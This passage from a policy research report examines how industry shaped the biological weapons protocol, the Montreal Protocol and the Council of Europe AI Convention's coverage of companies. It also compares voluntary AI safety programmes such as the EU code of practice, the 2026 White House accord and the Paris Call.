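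In *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, a 2007 thesis comparing the two treaties, Winzoski concludes that drug and biotechnology companies played only a minor part in the protocol's rejection. They may have mattered more before then. The limits on sampling and access fit the companies' requests and made the visits less likely to find anything, so American officials could then complain that the protocol was too weak. But the US government had its own reasons to want the limits, and it had also pressed for loopholes for defence laboratories.

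American companies' objections were not inevitable. European drug companies, often parts of the same multinational groups, helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol. Their products and secrets were similar to those of the American companies, but their governments wanted an agreement and asked for their help. In Washington, the industry organisations took no public position on Tóth's text. The talks ended in the early hours of 18 August 2001, when the negotiating group could not agree even on its final report (Acronym Institute, 2001).

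### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the evidence, but in 1975 promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone.

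The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed further limits in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them. New limits became less likely after Ronald Reagan became president, and DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes.

In September 1986 the Alliance changed its position and accepted an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions later the same month. Neither asked for deep cuts, but a year later in Montreal, states agreed that industrialised countries would halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

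On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three US senators to honour the company's 1975 promise, saying that the science did not justify dramatic reductions in CFCs. On 15 March a large scientific review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

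Four causes probably contributed, but they mattered at different times.

- Science explains the decision of 1988 better than the one in 1986. British researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but scientists still disagreed about its cause when the Alliance changed its position. In March 1988, DuPont reversed a policy that its chairman had defended less than three weeks earlier, and the new findings were the main thing that had changed.
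- Expected regulation explains the first move better. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency, which had then accepted a timetable for deciding on new limits. American producers faced the prospect of rules that would not apply to their European competitors, and an international limit would apply to both.
- Substitutes made it possible to accept limits. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them without regulation. Some Europeans suspected that the company already had a replacement ready. Its refusal to support a phase-out in early March 1988 is hard to square with that suspicion.
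- Competition gave DuPont a reason to move early, since a company with a large research budget could expect to do well in a new market. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford to lose them.

The companies did not write the 50% cut, which went well beyond what they had requested. Their change of position may still have helped the American negotiators, who wanted strong controls and faced opponents inside their own government. Those opponents had a harder time arguing that limits would ruin American industry after DuPont, its main producer, had asked for some. But the American negotiators also had the support of several other governments, so it is impossible to say whether the protocol would have been weaker without DuPont.

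### Experts from companies on the technical panels

The companies' contribution is easier to see after 1987. The protocol requires its parties to review the controls regularly, using expert assessments. Company engineers joined officials and academics on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees, which dealt with uses such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. Members served as individuals, although many still worked for firms with an interest in the result.

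The committees brought together makers and users of the old chemicals and companies that sold alternatives. If one member claimed nothing could replace a solvent, another might already have replaced it. Electronics manufacturers, for example, found they could clean many circuit boards with water-based products or change the soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Assessments in 1989 found that industry could eliminate nearly all CFC use by 2000, which gave governments more confidence to tighten the limits.

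This arrangement worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. In 1997 the parties agreed that industrialised countries would stop using it by 2005, with exemptions for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A government applies for an exemption, an expert committee reviews the application, and the parties decide.

The United States asked to use more than a third as much methyl bromide in 2005 as it had used in 1991, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Other governments and environmental groups objected that this was far too much for an exemption. The parties needed an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to settle the first requests, and they approved most of the American one. Growers argued that the alternatives cost more or failed in their soils. Critics replied that farmers had little reason to adopt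 alternatives while they could keep using methyl bromide.

The experts could measure how well another fumigant killed worms in a particular field, but "economically feasible" also required a judgement about how much profit a grower should lose. Growers had more influence over that judgement because they supplied much of the cost data and could appeal to their own government. They delayed the phase-out for some uses by about a decade but did not stop it. The exemptions shrank over time, and the American allowance for 2016 was about 1% of the 1991 amount.

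### What differed between the three treaties

| | Chemical weapons treaty | Biological weapons protocol | Montreal Protocol (CFCs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Companies had already stopped making weapons and could keep their civilian products | Companies could keep their products, but a valuable strain had no replacement if a rival obtained it | DuPont expected to have substitutes within about five years |
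| Inspection | Intrusive, but trials and managed access reduced the risk | The companies thought visits would endanger strains and reputations | No international plant inspections; governments reported production and trade |
| Reputation | Opposing a ban would have revived memories of Vietnam | Companies could support a ban and still criticise visits | DuPont had a public promise to keep |
| Expected regulation | The association expected a treaty and wanted to shape it | The companies' home government was itself sceptical | American producers expected domestic limits |

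Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one condition, but some comparisons within them help. PhRMA supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, but opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Concern for reputation cannot explain the difference, because its members needed public trust in both cases. The risks of inspection can explain at least part of it. The chemical treaty mostly concerned substances that few drug companies made, while the biological visits would have reached the living organisms at the centre of their business.

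Inspection risk alone did not determine a company's position. European drug companies, like their American counterparts, had strains to protect, but they worked with governments that intended to reach an agreement. An American company could reasonably expect its own government to block the visits, and because the talks required consensus, one government's objection would be enough. The company therefore had less reason to pay for trial inspections or propose a procedure it could accept. The chemical companies did both because they thought inspectors would come anyway.

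## Why does the first binding AI treaty cover companies only in part?

American drug companies could rely on their own government to resist biological inspections. AI companies had a similar advantage between 2022 and 2024, when the Council of Europe negotiated its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI, and it largely got its way. This outcome favored AI developers, but it is much harder to show that they caused it.

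The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, and countries outside Europe have joined its treaties on cybercrime and data protection.

### From a feasibility study to a draft

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Member states made the decisions, but other governments, international organisations, companies, academics and campaign groups could speak, submit written comments and join working groups. In December 2020 the preparatory committee favoured a binding framework convention over a non-binding text or changes to older treaties.

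A consultation in the spring of 2021 drew 260 responses. Hoxtell, who studied the talks for the Global Public Policy Institute, found broad support for a binding treaty but disagreement about whether it should regulate companies directly. A minority, mainly from companies and technical bodies, feared rigid rules would hold back innovation. Some respondents thought self-regulation could supplement or even replace binding rules. According to De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, the preparatory committee still recommended in its final report of December 2021 that the treaty cover AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors".

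A second body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Its first draft, from June 2022, defined an "AI provider" and an "AI user" and applied to both public and private actors. Because companies were covered when negotiations began, some government had to ask for their removal.

The EU was still writing its own AI Act, and the European Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Commission officials therefore deliberately delayed the talks until the EU's member states gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation started the following spring.

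### A drafting group for states only

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the talks, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They could negotiate, but only the Council's members could vote. The Council wanted a treaty with worldwide reach, so signatures mattered more than votes, and a government that might refuse to sign could bargain as hard as one with a vote. The European Commission represented the EU's 27 countries. Hoxtell found that it and the United States dominated the talks.

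Companies and campaign groups needed observer status, which the member states grant by consensus. The plenary meetings included 68 people from civil society, universities and industry. Industry participants included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce, one of the three associations that represent business in the UN human rights talks.

But at its second meeting, the committee had a drafting group of "potential Parties", meaning the EU and the states that might join the treaty, write the text rather than the plenary. Observers objected at the third meeting, in January 2023, and the committee took note of their concerns but kept the group as it was. De Capitani, citing a press report from that month, writes that the American delegation had opposed publishing the first draft because it did not want outsiders to know its positions. Officials gave Hoxtell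 different reasons for the closed group. They expected it to work faster, and they thought governments would speak more frankly in private, since their positions had been leaking.

The rule excluded both industry and civil society. Observers could comment on the drafts that the committee circulated, but they had little time to do so, and the drafting group's documents were confidential, so an association could not show them to its members. Before the last plenary, in March 2024, De Capitani expected campaigners to have less than 24 hours to read the revised text. Members of the US Congress had asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, to support an open, transparent and inclusive process.

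Being shut out of the drafting group probably hurt campaigners more than it hurt companies. An American company could still put its case to officials in Washington, whose colleagues were in the group. Human rights groups also wrote to officials, but on whether the treaty should cover companies, they were asking the US government to abandon its position.

### Opt-in or opt-out

Hoxtell reports that the United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI. By early June 2023 it had formally proposed a treaty that would bind public bodies and let each state declare whether, and how far, the treaty would also apply to companies. Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom supported this opt-in. The EU proposed an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them.

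Both an opt-in and an opt-out would let a government choose whether the treaty covers its companies. An opt-in would leave companies out until the government announced that it was including them. Under an opt-out, they would be covered by default, and a government that wanted to spare them would have to publicly exempt them from a human rights treaty.

| Version | Companies, if a government makes no choice | What a government may choose |
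|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2022 | Covered like public bodies | Nothing |
| US opt-in | Outside the treaty, unless they act for a public body | To extend the treaty to them |
| EU opt-out | Covered | To exempt them |
| Adopted text, 2024 | The government must still address the risks they create | To apply the treaty's principles to them, or to take other measures |

The committee's consolidated draft of July 2023 dropped the two definitions and the direct coverage of private actors, but the EU did not accept this as final. The plenary of 23–26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe and had a vote, although some accounts describe all five governments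 as observers. The negotiators reached a compromise in March.

### What Article 3 requires

The compromise is in Article 3, which divides companies into two groups. Under its first paragraph, "Each Party shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". For all other companies, a party "shall address risks and impacts" from their AI activities. It must submit a declaration stating whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

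Suppose a developer's model screens benefit claims for a ministry and job applicants for a supermarket. Every party has to apply the convention to the ministry's system, including its rules on transparency, non-discrimination and remedies. What it must do about the supermarket's system depends on its declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* contains three such declarations, and they differ a good deal:

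- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors.
- The EU will apply them through the AI Act. The companies' actual duties therefore come from EU legislation, which the EU can amend without consulting the treaty's other parties.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" and does not name any.

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. This is mostly right, since no state has to apply the treaty's principles to companies' ordinary commercial AI. But the American proposal of 2023 would have let a government ignore those companies, whereas the adopted text obliges every party to do something about them and to explain publicly what it has chosen. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing the requirement to explain. The obligation's weakness is the word "appropriate", which the treaty does not define, so a government could point to a few existing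 consumer and privacy laws and say it had complied.

### Security, research and the Assembly's objection

Article 3 also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

The two main negotiators swapped sides on national security. EU governments had already insisted on excluding it from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. Hoxtell's interviewees said the United States wanted to include it, partly because governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, would then find it harder to join. De Capitani seems to list the exemption among the things the United States and its allies wanted. The states' positions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right. The available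 accounts attribute the exemption to governments, and none mentions a company asking for it.

Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption may matter more to AI developers, because they may train and test a model for months before releasing it, and much of that work could be exempt. Campaigners wanted clear duties from the design stage onwards. Officials resisted because they feared that detailed rules on research would stifle innovation, an argument companies had also made in the 2021 consultation. Hoxtell describes this as a minor dispute and reports no company campaign on it.

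Before ministers could adopt the treaty, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which consists of members of national parliaments, had to give its opinion. It welcomed the text but said unanimously that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole". It urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it. It also proposed amendments, including a provision on health and the environment and a requirement that states restrict or ban some uses of AI. The Assembly could only advise, however, and on 17 May 2024 the ministers adopted the treaty with the separate treatment of companies still in it.

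### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed that day. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* on the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua.

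The treaty is therefore not yet in force. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Four more ratifications are needed. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, and none of them had ratified by that October.

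Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article drawing on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why governments that signed the treaty have been slow to ratify it. Besides facing the usual delays at home, they may not want the treaty to limit their choices while their competitors stay outside it. Enough ratifications would set up the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret and monitor the treaty and could impose such limits. Signing has already given these governments good publicity. The EU could move first because it had the AI Act ready.

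The concession on companies helped to obtain an American signature, but the United States looks particularly unlikely to ratify the treaty. Hoxtell did not expect ratification under President Trump, and Lamont, in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (March 2024), already doubted that the Senate would approve any major new human rights treaty.

### What did companies ask for?

The clearest written request came late, in January 2024, as the plenary was about to discuss the question. Three American technology associations wrote to Blinken: the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they urged him "not to endorse the inclusion of binding private sector requirements". They said such requirements could encourage more foreign regulations that discriminated against American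 companies. They also argued that elected leaders at home should decide, as US lawmakers were still debating how to regulate AI.

The associations, which wanted an exemption for companies, were answering a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had asked the US government to oppose one. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* summarises the exchange, but its headline wrongly presents the associations as opposing the exemption.

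Other campaigners sent all the negotiating parties an open letter calling for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security. It had 130 signatories when the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) announced it. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024), a version dated 5 March, lists trade unions, refugee organisations, youth groups and an alliance of investors among its supporters. Another letter, *Open Letter Urges Government of Canada to Reject Private Sector Carve-Out*, went to five Canadian ministers. The campaigners lobbied more widely than the three associations, which wrote to a single government that already agreed with them.

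Companies that took part in the talks said little. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, they wanted the treaty to fit the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act, and to define AI clearly and narrowly. They also warned against imposing the same duties on companies that play different roles in building and using a system. They saw some value in a binding treaty on human rights and realised early that it would not burden them much, because American companies expected it to create no new rules for them and European companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

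Business attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after July 2023, when the committee released a draft that no longer covered companies directly. This suggests that companies were content with the draft, but it does not show who made the change.

### Did the companies change the text?

The associations' letter meets the first part of the four-part test, because it is dated and contains a specific request. It probably meets the second too, since it went to the minister whose department was negotiating, although there is no public record of how his officials responded.

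It fails on the third, because the direct coverage of companies had disappeared from the draft about six months before the letter arrived, and the United States had proposed its opt-in even earlier. The letter could still have discouraged the US government from conceding at the end, but there is no sign that the government was wavering, and it was threatening not to sign the treaty at about the time the letter arrived. The final text also gave the associations less than they had asked for, since it obliges parties to address the risks that companies create.

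The timing of the 2021 consultation responses fits industry influence better, because they came before any draft. But the preparatory committee had read them when it recommended covering private actors, and their warnings about rigid rules were too general to connect easily to a clause that changed two years later.

Companies wanted the treaty's definition of AI to follow the OECD's, and the adopted definition is close to both the OECD's and the AI Act's. That match doesn't by itself show industry influence, because governments had written or endorsed those earlier texts themselves and had an obvious interest in using one definition everywhere.

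The evidence that campaigners influenced the treaty is somewhat better. Hoxtell credits them with some wording in the explanatory report published alongside the treaty and with helping to secure Article 16, which requires assessments of an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Officials confirmed that campaigners' arguments had affected their positions. But the campaigners lost on the two questions that mattered most to them, the treaty's coverage of companies and its coverage of national security.

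These findings depend heavily on interviews, and Hoxtell cites only seven. Both officials and industry representatives have reason to play down lobbying. Officials prefer to present a policy as the government's own, and companies gain nothing from taking credit for a loophole. The falling attendance supports the interviewees' account without depending on anyone's memory or candour.

### How far do government interests explain the result?

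The lack of a US federal law on AI is the strongest alternative explanation. Congress was still debating whether to regulate companies, so the Biden administration could act only under existing law, and its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. If US negotiators had accepted general duties for private companies, they would have promised something the administration had no power to deliver.

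The treatment of government contractors supports this explanation. The United States accepted that the treaty would cover companies working for public authorities because existing law already gave the government that power. Its position therefore followed the limits of its legal authority quite closely. Large technology firms sell a good deal to governments, so if companies had written the American position, they might have tried to exclude contractors too. This evidence is not conclusive, because contractors already have to accept whatever conditions their customers set.

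The lack of a federal law may itself be partly due to the companies. If their lobbying helped to prevent one, they also narrowed the treaty, even without approaching any negotiators. The three associations used the missing law as an argument for leaving companies out. The record of the Strasbourg talks cannot show how much companies had contributed to Congress's delay.

The need for Senate approval explains less, because it gave American negotiators a reason to be cautious in general but not to oppose covering private companies in particular. As Lamont pointed out, the narrower text did little to improve the chances of ratification.

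The EU's interests explain why it gave way. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred a treaty with many signatories to an ambitious one that few would join. They also lost little by conceding, because the AI Act would cover companies in the EU whatever the treaty said, and officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. For the same reason, it made sense for European companies to lobby on the Act instead.

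Together, these government interests are enough to explain the wording of Article 3. Companies may still have helped form the American position before the talks began, and the best place to look for evidence would be records of their meetings with US officials in 2021 and 2022. Without such records, their influence on the treaty's scope cannot be shown.

Companies will have further chances to shape how the treaty works. The Conference of the Parties will write its rules of procedure only after the treaty enters into force, and it may later consider protocols or amendments. The states that ratify first will decide how much access companies and campaigners have to the Conference. In October 2026, Microsoft, which attended the negotiations, signed a cooperation agreement in Strasbourg with the Council of Europe, which hosts the treaty (Daws, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the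 agreement as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because it was signed more than two years after the treaty's adoption, the agreement is no evidence about how states drafted the treaty, but it gives Microsoft a formal relationship with the treaty's host before the Conference has met.

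## Which voluntary AI programmes could become treaty text?

A government that joins the Council of Europe's convention could argue that its companies' voluntary commitments count as "other appropriate measures" for dealing with the private sector. A voluntary programme can also replace a treaty, fill the gap before one applies, or give states a reason to leave a subject out. Parts of the AI programmes of 2025 and 2026 are also detailed enough for negotiators to copy into a treaty.

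### From White House promises to company frameworks

In July 2023 seven American developers promised President Biden that they would test new models before release, protect them from theft and share information about their risks. A White House fact sheet from that September, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, presents the promises as steps to take "now" while the administration worked on regulation. The companies intended the commitments to last until rules on substantially the same issues took effect. The programme was meant as a stopgap, like the tanker owners' scheme of 1969, but Congress passed no comprehensive law to replace it.

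At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining which dangers it will test for, at what point a risk becomes intolerable and what it will do then. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which each company set for itself.

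The safety framework is the best example so far of an AI company's practice moving into law. Anthropic published one in September 2023, drawing on ideas from METR, a non-profit group that tests models. The Seoul commitments spread the practice to other developers in 2024. In 2025 the EU's code of practice included it, and a California law required the largest developers to publish one. The companies' documents predate the public rules and share a distinctive structure with them, which is good evidence of borrowing. It is weaker evidence of company influence, because METR had helped to develop the idea and the British government had asked developers for such policies in 2023. The rules make writing a framework a duty but do not set a common level of risk at which a developer must stop.

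### How the EU code connects to a binding law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more legal weight than the other programmes because it helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act sets out these duties briefly, and the code describes how to meet them.

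Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others registered to take part, and the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers had better access than most participants, though they did not write the code. The EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to invite model providers to help draw up a code, and gives civil society and academics a supporting role. Developers also attended separate workshops with the experts. The AI Office had a practical reason for this, since developers know most about how they test their models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that the arrangement favoured large technology companies.

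It is difficult to say what the companies gained from this access. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the March 2025 draft made that assessment optional. Many companies had asked for a lighter code, but the US government was also publicly attacking European AI regulation at the time, and the experts had to keep the code within the Act, so the change fails the fourth question of the influence test.

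Campaigners claim successes too. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie directs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French group that works on major risks from AI. *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026) lists his contributions to all three rounds of the code and recommendations that the drafters adopted word for word. An exact match would be strong evidence of influence if his submission was older than the draft, although several participants may have proposed the same words.

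By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must prove compliance differently from companies that signed the code. If the Commission asks how a developer assesses whether its models could help with cyberattacks, a signatory can show that it followed the code's procedure, while a company that has not signed must describe its own procedure and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. This arrangement lasts until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, which companies could then use instead.

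If either developer has broken the law, the Act allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. In October Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the first enforcement steps, requests to developers for safety information, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*.

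The code is precise about some duties and flexible about others. A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model may have been involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. Independent evaluators must test a model with systemic risk unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

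### Four layers of control in the White House accord

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of 29 September 2026 is less than 400 words long. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign, as The Standard reported. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

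1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that the model does not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
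4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external audit is the most useful of these for a treaty, but it checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether they are strict enough. A company that decides to check only one conversation in 10,000 for requests about weapons passes if it does so reliably. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Companies can choose their own, without a government licence, which Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts as an advantage because licensing could slow innovation. But being able to choose its auditor also lets a developer avoid one known to be strict.

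The accord's verbs weaken it further. Its central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The companies use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly and set standards. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security Newswire, says that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. Its writer, who negotiated with companies for the US committee on foreign investment, also considers the accord less detailed than the commitments of 2023.

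This criticism is mostly right, but the document ends with the firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That wording could matter in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute suggests that the commission could punish a developer that breaks its public promise. The commission's lawyers would find it easier to show that a company had no external auditor than that its controls were not "robust". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord itself creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

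The signatories also accept that later "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the companies' own list could become the starting point for a statute. That statute could then influence a treaty. In the Council of Europe talks, American negotiators would accept binding duties only where existing law already gave the government power over companies. If Congress made external audits compulsory, a future American delegation could accept a treaty duty to require them, but it would also have a reason to refuse anything stricter.

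The accord refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but does not define a frontier model. Read literally, those words might exclude a company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally, although the first layer covers training. An executive order of the same day asked for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. Whoever writes that definition could affect the scope of later American rules, and perhaps of the treaty language the United States proposes.

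OpenAI had already offered a blueprint for federal legislation that includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. One commentator in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint lists obligations that must be met in sequence but leaves their prerequisites unstated. A treaty that copied the list would have the same problem, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody has decided what the auditor should measure.

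### Governments and companies sign the same text in Paris

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and others, in person and by video. The Élysée published the declaration that followed as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Netherlands' version ends with the signatures of nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia).

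Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted only six governments but ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. The Call is open to new signatures, which may explain part of the difference. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The French presidency described the text as the first to unite AI companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That overlooks the Seoul commitments, which companies from several countries made two years earlier. Joint texts are not new either, since companies and governments both backed France's 2018 call on security in cyberspace. Most of the companies already knew the subject. Seven of the nine had attended the G7 working lunch on AI in Évian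 in June, judging by the list in KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), and six had signed the EU code in 2025.

A company that has publicly accepted a duty in a joint text will find it awkward to call the same duty unworkable when states negotiate a treaty. But companies must agree to the wording before they sign, so governments may start treaty talks from a text that developers have already approved. Some of the governments also have a financial interest in a signatory. Canada, for instance, had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before both signed, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.

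In the Paris Call's strongest commitment, developers promise to build in a way to shut down any model "within their control", including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This covers unreleased models, which the Council of Europe's convention may leave out through its research exemption. The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch those copies off. For open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users may remove the safeguards.

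The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed outside evaluation could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practices. Another passage commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise. That could be demanding in the EU, but it adds little in a country that has set no standards.

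Governments also promise less than some reports of the Call suggest. In the text, they "recognize the need" for laws clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, whereas ABC Color reported a commitment to clarify it. They do commit to secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation over incidents would help.

In September, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a statement by 22 political leaders that the Paris text cites, urged companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Paris text, which companies helped to produce, omits mandatory testing. But France and the United Kingdom signed only the Paris text, so the softer wording may have suited them as well. Without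 the drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell whether a developer or a government asked for the change.

### "Lacks teeth"

Stanciuc reports CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and also notes the absence of shared limits on risk. CeSIA had criticised the New Delhi summit in similar terms earlier in the year, in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). CeSIA has an interest in stronger rules, as its director works towards binding international "red lines" and lists a role evaluating the risk of harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office.

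The Call's text supports the complaint. It contains no deadline, penalty or body to check compliance, and each developer remains free to decide when a risk is too high. The Élysée's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions either, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but did not expect them to work without regulators to follow them up.

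Macron has suggested enforcing such principles by tying them to market access. In a video address, he said AI models should undergo audits and certification in advance, roughly as toys do, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus. Manufacturers cannot legally sell toys in the EU that don't meet European safety requirements. A similar rule for frontier models would apply to Google and Meta as well as to the companies that signed in Paris, and the EU could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

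The proposal is still vague. In an interview reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron said companies would accept the principle of prior audits before making models available to children. He promised to pursue European regulation and to press the United States and Canada to follow. The audits were part of a separate charter on children, which the Élysée wanted to use to inform legislation in France and the EU. The French government openly treats at least one voluntary text as preparation for law. The Paris Call itself sets no conditions on market access.

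### What the texts require

| | EU code (2025) | White House accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | General-purpose models; the safety chapter covers those with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | "Frontier models", with no definition | "Frontier models", with no definition |
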